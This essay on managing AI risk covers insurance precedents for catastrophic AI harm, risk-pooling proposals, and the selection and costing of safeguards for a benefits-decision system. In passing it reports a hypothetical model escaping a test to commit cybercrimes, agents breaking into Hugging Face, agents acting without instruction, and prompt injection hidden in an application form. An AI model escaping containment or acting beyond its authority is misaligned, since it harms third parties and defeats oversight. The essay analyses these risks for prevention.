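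The nuclear insurance pool seems to have priced the risk fairly well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operating a reactor, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. That accuracy may partly reflect caution rather than skill, because insurers usually add a margin for uncertainty, which makes their prices look well informed whenever the official estimate is too low. The pool's ratings of individual plants are stronger evidence of skill, since they broadly match those of the federal regulator.

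The pool already insured the operator of Three Mile Island when the plant had its accident in 1979, and good pricing did not prevent it. Afterwards, nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. They also created a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insures only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to help set premiums. Trout reports that serious safety incidents have since become less than a tenth as common.

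It is hard to say how much of this improvement insurers caused. The institute relied mainly on pressure from other operators, backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Trout recounts that the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to that regulator. The mutual also covers the operators' own losses, such as damaged equipment, while the joint pool covers claims by the public. As Trout notes, moral hazard is usually worse when strangers suffer the harm, so this mutual's success may not carry over to one that covers AI developers' liability.

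Terrorism insurance shows how suddenly cover can disappear. Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they then excluded terrorism or raised their prices. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Some construction projects stopped because banks would not lend without insurance, and the government had to support the market. Insurers now use models of possible attacks, which their underwriters consider very uncertain but better than nothing. This history provides evidence about pricing but little about whether insurers make attacks rarer.

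Cyber insurers have usually made money, even in bad years. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, but claims used up only 32.4% of that year's premiums. Their worst losses came with a wave of ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, when many people suddenly switched to working from home. But Schwarcz and Wolff date the rise in claims to 2019, before the pandemic began, so the pandemic can't fully explain it. Profits also don't show that customers are safer, since an insurer can profit from any level of harm if it charges enough.

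Trout concludes from these cases that insurers price a risk reasonably well once they know it exists, even with little data, but do badly with risks they haven't imagined. Some AI risks are already known. Trout's 2025 paper gave the example of a model that escapes from a test and commits cybercrimes, causing a catastrophic accident that harms third parties. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, though they did much less damage than he had in mind.

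Frontier AI developers, like nuclear operators, are few and large, so an insurer could inspect each one closely. In other respects, AI risk is more like the risk of hacking, because many customers depend on the same software, incidents are easy to hide, and the technology changes quickly.

### Who could pay above private limits

Suppose a developer causes $30 billion of harm. Its insurance pays $2 billion and its own assets cover another $10 billion, which leaves $18 billion unpaid. Other developers, investors or taxpayers could pay the rest, or the victims could bear that loss themselves.

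*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes a mutual of frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and share the cost of research. Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani co-founded AIUC, and Kvist used to work for Anthropic. All three authors have expertise that such a mutual might pay for, although a non-profit insurer could also take business from AIUC. They had made a more general case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which begins with the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752.

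A mutual of five developers can't spread a loss very far, unlike Franklin's, which could spread one family's loss over many houses. If each developer pays $200 million a year, the fund has $5 billion after five years without a claim, and the disaster in the example would leave it $13 billion short. The members would have to pay more afterwards, just when customers and investors might be leaving the whole industry. Trout concedes that pooling works poorly for such risks. He favours a mutual mainly because members with money at stake would have a reason to inspect one another.

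That reason may not be enough, because members could also agree on weak standards, especially under negligence law, or use safety rules against a smaller rival. Trout notes that American law already exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, but not if they organise a boycott. The mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily reject a developer, and it would need published standards to justify turning away a dangerous one.

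A similar proposal on Lawfare would make frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them couldn't pay. It is modeled on the state associations that pay claims when an insurer fails. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), each developer would then gain from sharing its safety tools, because a rival's disaster would cost it money too. But the history of nuclear power suggests this incentive may not be enough. Since 1975, American nuclear operators have had to help pay for one another's largest accidents, though only after an accident happens. Trout points out that they still didn't build a strong safety body until after Three Mile Island.

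AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors lend money at a high interest rate, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. This brings in money from outside the insurance industry. However, the contract has to define the disaster, and investors get their money back if nobody notices it before the bond expires.

A government could promise to pay for losses above a fixed amount, as the United States did for nuclear power and later for terrorism. Some people in the industry want it to do the same for AI, Hindustan Times reports. Cyber insurers have asked for similar help for years, but Schwarcz and Wolff explain that it has been hard to decide which attacks would count as catastrophic and what insurers should do in return.

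Government support can also increase the risk. The lack of insurance kept utilities out of nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act helped bring them in. If taxpayers cover the worst losses for free, developers have less reason to prevent those losses and more reason to expand. A government could reduce this effect by charging a premium and setting safety conditions, but it would find the risk as hard to measure as an insurer would.

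Some proposals aim to use insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, recommends four policy changes to build a strong American market for AI insurance with this goal. Insurance could make each system safer but still increase total harm if it leads to wider use. For example, if cover makes each agent 20% less likely to cause an accident but doubles the number of agents, accidents rise by 60%.

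Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes a cheaper step that doesn't require anyone to promise a payment. The US government already makes insurers estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter would have it do the same for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would have to look for AI losses hidden in their ordinary policies before a disaster revealed them. The estimates would depend heavily on the scenarios and would miss any disaster that nobody thought to include.

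If no one else agrees to pay, the victims bear the remaining $18 billion. Governments often provide emergency help anyway, so taxpayers may carry part of the risk without having charged for it or set any conditions.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Liability, insurance and compensation funds all assume that victims, courts and insurers still exist after a disaster. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that these arrangements therefore fail when the harm is existential. It argues that only rules that apply beforehand would work, such as licences, independent tests and the power to halt a project.

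An insurer's own accounts show the problem. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 billion accident, and its policy pays up to $2 billion. It also has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that leaves nobody to make a claim. The insurer expects to pay

$$0.01 \times \$2\ \text{billion} + 0.001 \times \$0 = \$20\ \text{million}$$

a year. A safeguard that halves both risks saves it $10 million, so it may insist on that safeguard. One that prevents only the worse disaster saves it nothing. The insurer then has no more financial reason than the developer to demand it, even though it would prevent far more harm.

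The proposals differ in what they could still do before such a loss:

| Proposal | What might still help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | Members inspect one another and share safety research | They save no claims by preventing a disaster that ends all claims |
| Joint liability | Developers watch their rivals to avoid smaller bills | The largest bill never arrives |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors demand more interest from a developer that seems dangerous | They have no reason to charge for a disaster after which money is worthless |
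| Government backstop | Officials can attach safety conditions | The promise of payment has no value |
| Pricing hypothetical disasters | Insurers and officials may find a route to disaster that they can block | A cost in dollars understates the harm |
| No extra payer | Nothing | Developers' incentives stay as they are |

Like punitive damages for smaller accidents, insurance helps here only when a small accident and an irreversible disaster have the same cause.

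Compulsory insurance could also act as a licence, since a developer that couldn't find cover would have to stop. Trout considers it a hollow victory if AI development halts only because nobody will sell a policy. Someone who fears an irreversible disaster might welcome the halt, but couldn't rely on insurers to impose it, because they would never have to pay for such a disaster and so might not refuse to cover it. A regulator could refuse permission because of the danger itself.

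## Choosing and combining strategies for one deployment

Few AI deployments could cause a disaster after which no one could make an insurance claim, but the people in charge of any deployment still have to choose among the strategies, combine them and decide how much risk to accept. Suppose a public agency wants an AI system to decide applications for benefits. A wrong refusal can leave a family without rent money, and a wrong approval can go unnoticed for years.

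### The engineers' order of preference

Safety engineers usually rank measures by type and start at the top of the list:

| Type of measure | In the benefits system | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Caseworkers decide and the agency uses no AI | Caseworkers who do less harm than the AI would |
| Substitute something safer | A conventional program applies fixed rules to simple applications | Rules that fit the applicants |
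| Isolate the hazard | The AI drafts decisions but can't issue them | Access limits that hold |
| Proceduralise | Staff follow a written routine for checking each draft | Careful staff, every time |

The list starts with elimination, because a removed hazard needs no further attention, and ends with procedures, because they can fail when someone is tired, new to the job or in a hurry. Longer versions add guards and automatic cut-outs between isolation and procedures, and put protective equipment last.

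The order ranks types of measure, so a good procedure can still work better than a poor substitute. For example, a program with fixed rules may refuse everyone whose circumstances its designers didn't foresee. The order also leaves out cost and lost benefits, so it can't determine whether the agency should do without AI. Its main use is to make designers explain why nothing higher on the list will work before they rely on staff to be careful.

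### Three questions that shorten the list

Gutfraind's catalogue lists more than 110 strategies, too many to consider for every project. Gutfraind and Bier therefore begin with three questions drawn from their experience building AI systems: how much is at stake, what resources the project has, and whether it faces adversaries. The answers usually cut the list to a few dozen.

Gutfraind and Bier recommend measures built into the design, such as access control, for a simple tool that reports data to trained staff and changes nothing. Reactive measures suit projects where detection is cheap to build and leaves enough time to act. Larger systems also justify staff training, an incident team, a formal search for hazards and monitoring after release. Projects with adversaries need specialised defences as well, and Gutfraind and Bier count an out-of-control AI as a possible adversary.

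The benefits system has high stakes, and fraudsters will try to deceive it, so the agency should consider nearly every category. The questions help less with choosing between categories, because "impact" doesn't distinguish an error that someone reports the next day from one that nobody ever finds. The agency should also ask who would notice each kind of failure, how soon, and whether anyone could undo it. Some wrongly refused applicants will reveal the error by appealing, but people who are overpaid have little reason to report it.

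Gutfraind has also used a language model to search the catalogue for measures that suit each part of a system. He included a fictional system, such as a mine in space, so that the model couldn't repeat a solution from its training data. He found the suggestions plausible and useful, particularly when they drew on less popular strategies, but also "invariably superficial and infeasible", so an engineer still has to turn them into a design.

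### The risk and control matrix

Once the agency has a shortlist, it can draw up a risk and control matrix. Each row is a risk, each column is a control, and a mark means that the control addresses the risk. With invented yearly costs, the matrix might look like this:

| Risk | Automatic checker | Caseworker team | Forgery scanner | Second AI provider | Access limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
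| Wrong payment | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Forged documents | | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Outage | | ✓ | | ✓ | |
| Leaked records | | | | | ✓ |
| **Yearly cost** | $140,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |

Gutfraind treats the choice as a minimum set cover problem. In the version with costs, the agency looks for the cheapest set of controls that together cover every risk in the matrix. Here that is the caseworker team and the access limits, at $350,000. If the agency instead repeatedly buys whichever control costs least per newly covered risk, it ends up with the access limits, checker, scanner and second provider, at $410,000. The agency can compare all 32 combinations of five controls by hand, but the 111 strategies in the catalogue have about $10^{33}$ combinations, so a large matrix needs software.

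Gutfraind advises people to review the computed answer, because it may break a constraint that nobody wrote down. A more basic weakness is that the cheapest set has no redundancy unless it is free. In this set, the controls for four of the five risks depend on the same caseworkers, so an overloaded team would leave all four risks uncontrolled at once. The agency can reduce this dependence by requiring two controls for the most serious risk. If it requires two for wrong refusals, the cheapest set also includes the automatic checker and costs $490,000.

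A control that stops 5% of errors also gets the same mark as one that stops 95%. To predict how much harm will remain, the agency has to replace the marks with measured rates.

### A trial on a working system

*Sustainability-focused Generative AI Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Shi and Gutfraind, 2025) is the best-documented attempt to apply the catalogue to a language-model system, though a modest one. It reviews an internal chatbot at a consumer electronics organisation. The chatbot answers questions about sustainability by looking up material in a knowledge base that the two researchers, both at Amazon, helped to curate.

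| Result of the review | Strategies | Share of 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Already in use | 34 | 31% |
| Not in use but highly promising | 17 | 15% |
| Neither | 60 | 54% |

Ten of the 34 strategies in use seemed particularly valuable. One was failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each part could fail and traces the consequences. The researchers suggest it for serious false answers that users have reported, such as errors about renewable energy investments. Gutfraind and Bier describe the 31% more loosely, as strategies the team had considered or already used.

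The trial shows that a checklist from other fields can give a software team ideas it had missed, but not that those ideas reduce failures. Shi and Gutfraind did not report error rates before and after, and the chatbot did not yet use any of the 17 promising strategies. Their evidence that the strategies work is a few sample answers, which they modified for publication and colour-coded by quality. In an example about recycled magnets, adding a knowledge base improved the answer more than adding a standing instruction did.

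Shi and Gutfraind acknowledge that they studied one organisation and that their staff's biases may have influenced the selection. The deployment was also low-risk, because the users were authenticated and a wrong answer about magnets would not interrupt anyone's income. A stronger trial would use a fixed set of test questions, add the promising strategies one at a time and count the errors after each change.

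### Four safeguards in one system

Suppose the benefits system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong. Each error does $2,000 of harm on average, so the total is $2 million a year. The agency considers four measures: leaving the most serious cases to caseworkers, adding a second checker, referring doubtful cases to a person, and buying insurance.

The gravest 5,000 applications account for 50 of the 1,000 errors, but each of those errors does $16,000 of harm. Excluding these cases therefore removes $800,000, or 40% of the harm. The checker catches 60% of the errors in the remaining cases, and referral halves the harm that is left:

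$$\$2{,}000{,}000 \times (1-0.4) \times (1-0.6) \times (1-0.5) = \$240{,}000$$

If the checker uses the same model as the system, it may miss the same errors. The beta-factor model describes such shared failures for identical components. Suppose this checker catches only 20%:

| After adding | Harm left with a checker that catches 60% | Harm left with a checker that catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
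| Exclusion of the gravest cases | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Second checker | $480,000 | $960,000 |
| Referral of doubtful cases | $240,000 | $480,000 |
| Insurance that pays $100,000 | $240,000 | $480,000 |

Insurance changes only who pays for a loss, and it is a poor way to cover losses that recur every year, because an insurer that expects to pay $100,000 a year will charge more than that. The agency would do better to insure against an unusually bad year, such as one in which a faulty update causes thousands of wrong decisions.

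The table gives the measures credit in the order in which the agency adds them, so it doesn't show what each one contributes to the finished system. To find that, the agency has to remove one measure at a time:

| Measure removed | Harm without it | What the measure saves |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | $400,000 | $160,000 |
| Checker that catches 60% | $600,000 | $360,000 |
| Referral | $480,000 | $240,000 |

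At $140,000 a year, the good checker is worth buying. The checker that shares the model's errors costs more than it saves, because it reduces the harm by only $120,000, from $600,000 to $480,000.

The agency therefore needs to know which checker it has, and auditing finished decisions is a slow way to find out. About 190 errors remain in 95,000 automated decisions with the good checker and about 380 with the poor one, so a random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain about two errors or about four, respectively. Even with the poor checker, there is roughly a one in four chance that an auditor would find two or fewer. Planting 100 known errors gives a much clearer answer, since the good checker should catch about 60 and the poor one about 20, provided the planted errors resemble real ones.

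The calculation makes two further assumptions that often fail. The first is that referral halves the harm from errors the checker missed, which are probably harder to recognise than the rest. If referral removes only 20% of that harm, $384,000 remains. The second is that caseworkers make no mistakes. If they are wrong in 0.5% of the gravest cases, and each mistake does the same $16,000 of harm, they add $400,000 of harm a year and raise the total from $240,000 to $640,000. Keeping those cases in the system, with the good checker and referrals, would result in a total of only $400,000. Excluding them therefore reduces harm only if caseworkers are wrong in fewer than 0.2% of them.

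### How safeguards interfere with one another

Six caseworkers have about 10,200 working hours a year between them. The 5,000 excluded cases take an hour each and the 9,500 referrals take half an hour each, which comes to 9,750 hours, so the team has just enough time. But the checker also sends the caseworkers every decision it flags as wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of correct decisions, it adds more than 5,000 cases and about 2,600 hours of work, leaving the team about 2,200 hours short.

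Staff who fall behind may start approving flagged cases without reading them. The harm would then return to $1.2 million, because the checker and the referrals both depend on a person to correct the error. The agency can avoid this by hiring more people, making the checker less sensitive or referring fewer cases. Under Chow's rule, it should assign a higher cost to referrals when the team is busy.

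The same people are the fallback when the system goes down. The system makes about 380 decisions a day, which would take caseworkers 190 hours, and the team has about 41 hours. If they dropped everything else, they could make roughly a fifth of those decisions. Speed is a separate problem for systems that act within seconds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

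Some combinations help. Deciding the gravest cases by hand keeps caseworkers in practice, so they are better able to take over during an outage.

Safeguards can also change how widely the agency uses the system. The four measures reduce the harm from $20 to $2.40 per decision, which makes it tempting to automate more. If the agency expands to a million decisions a year at the same rate, the yearly harm is $2.4 million, more than at the start. This may still be an improvement if people would have decided the extra cases less accurately, but the agency has to compare error rates to know. If caseworkers decide the gravest cases without mistakes, returning those cases to the system because it now has a checker would raise the yearly harm from $240,000 to $400,000.

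Insurance can have a similar effect through moral hazard. If the agency buys its $100,000 of cover and then saves money by ending referrals, the harm doubles to $480,000. An insurer could prevent this by making referrals a condition of the policy.

The EU AI Act addresses part of the problem. Under Article 9(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers of high-risk systems must consider how the Act's requirements for those systems interact. These include record-keeping and human oversight, but the provision doesn't mention the effect of insurance or of a decision to use the system more widely.

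### Who may accept the remaining risk

The agency retains any financial risk it hasn't transferred. It can do so deliberately, after estimating that $240,000 of harm remains, or by default, if it never makes the estimate. A deliberate decision is better because someone can later check it against the results.

Organisations usually record such decisions in a risk register, which lists each risk with its likely size, the chosen response and the person responsible. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, explains how registers kept by separate teams can feed a single organisation-wide risk profile that senior leaders oversee. This prevents a project manager from quietly accepting a risk that affects the whole organisation, and lets leaders see when several departments depend on the same model.

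Barrett and colleagues recommend setting tolerance thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks, and recording the measures a developer considered and the reasons for its choices. They also assign responsibility to whoever has the information and ability to act, especially where one organisation has much more of both than others in the supply chain. In this case, the model's developer should look for flaws in the model, while the agency should decide which applications are too serious to automate.

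These procedures suit risks that an organisation bears itself. The agency's leaders can accept the chance of legal costs on its behalf, but most of the $240,000 in this example falls on about 190 people a year, who lose around $1,260 each on average. From their point of view, the agency has imposed the loss, because they can't apply to a different agency and probably don't know that anyone has accepted a risk for them.

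If the errors repeatedly fall on the same group, such as applicants with irregular incomes, that group bears a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. The system is then harder to defend on the grounds that every applicant gains from faster decisions and that people made mistakes before the AI was introduced.

The agency can make its decision fairer by publishing the error rate, giving representatives of applicants a say in the limits, and letting people appeal to someone outside the agency. It can also repay everyone it finds it has wronged, which turns part of the imposed harm into a cost that the agency itself retains. But repayment doesn't reach people whose cases contain errors that nobody discovers, and it can't restore a tenancy lost in the meantime.

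A new model version or a change in benefit rules should also trigger a fresh decision on whether to accept the risk, because the $240,000 figure holds for only one model, one checker and one set of applicants.

### What standards and frameworks require

Three kinds of rule deal with these choices, and they differ most in how they treat the remaining risk:

| | NIST's framework | Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Developers' own frameworks |
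|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on providers of high-risk systems, once the duties apply | Mostly voluntary |
| Main subject | Any AI risk | The risks of one high-risk system | Severe harm from the most capable models |
| Order of measures | None | Design, then controls, then information and training | Stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities |
| Remaining risk | Within a tolerance the organisation sets | "Judged to be acceptable" | Within limits the developer sets |

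NIST's framework requires the least of its users but covers the most strategies. Barrett and colleagues list its main steps, which include setting a risk tolerance, deciding whether a project should proceed, choosing one of the four standard responses to each important risk, establishing a procedure for recovering from previously unknown risks, and providing a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The steps don't specify how much risk to tolerate, so an agency could follow all of them and still set its tolerance at $2 million.

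NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) remains the reference while NIST prepares a revision. In July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST also released a concept note in April 2026 for a separate guide on AI in critical infrastructure, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

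Article 9 of the EU AI Act ranks measures in much the same order as engineers do. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The list doesn't include insurance, so a provider can't use it to make a dangerous system acceptable. The Act treats systems that public authorities use to decide on essential benefits as high-risk. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 9 doesn't yet bind providers of these systems.

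The hard part is deciding what level of risk is acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the test in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness, cost-benefit analysis and more involvement of the people affected. The final text replaces "any" residual risk with the "relevant" residual risk of each hazard, but still doesn't specify an acceptable level.

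*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* would interpret the test partly through the safety-regulation principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. An organisation keeps adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. If another safeguard would cost the agency $150,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm, an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but the safety principle might require it because the cost isn't grossly out of proportion to the gain. A literal reading of "technically feasible", by contrast, could require a design change at almost any price.

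Developers' frameworks address a different set of dangers. In most of them, a developer promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It adds that most of this risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to write parts of it into law. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in September 2026 that the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's current policy relies on published roadmaps and risk reports.

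A model that gets 1% of benefit decisions wrong wouldn't cross any of these thresholds, so a developer's compliance with its own framework isn't evidence that the model is safe enough for the agency to use in deciding benefits.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices that NIST and two US security agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies advise doing a structured risk assessment before each training run, test or deployment, and starting or resuming only when leadership is satisfied. They also give developers a common basis for reporting by defining a near miss as an event in which no incident occurred, but one was about to happen or was reasonably easy to foresee.

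The practices apply to agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, even when the instruction came from an attacker. So if a fraudster hides a command in an application form and the benefits system carries it out, the agency would have to handle the case under its ordinary security rules.
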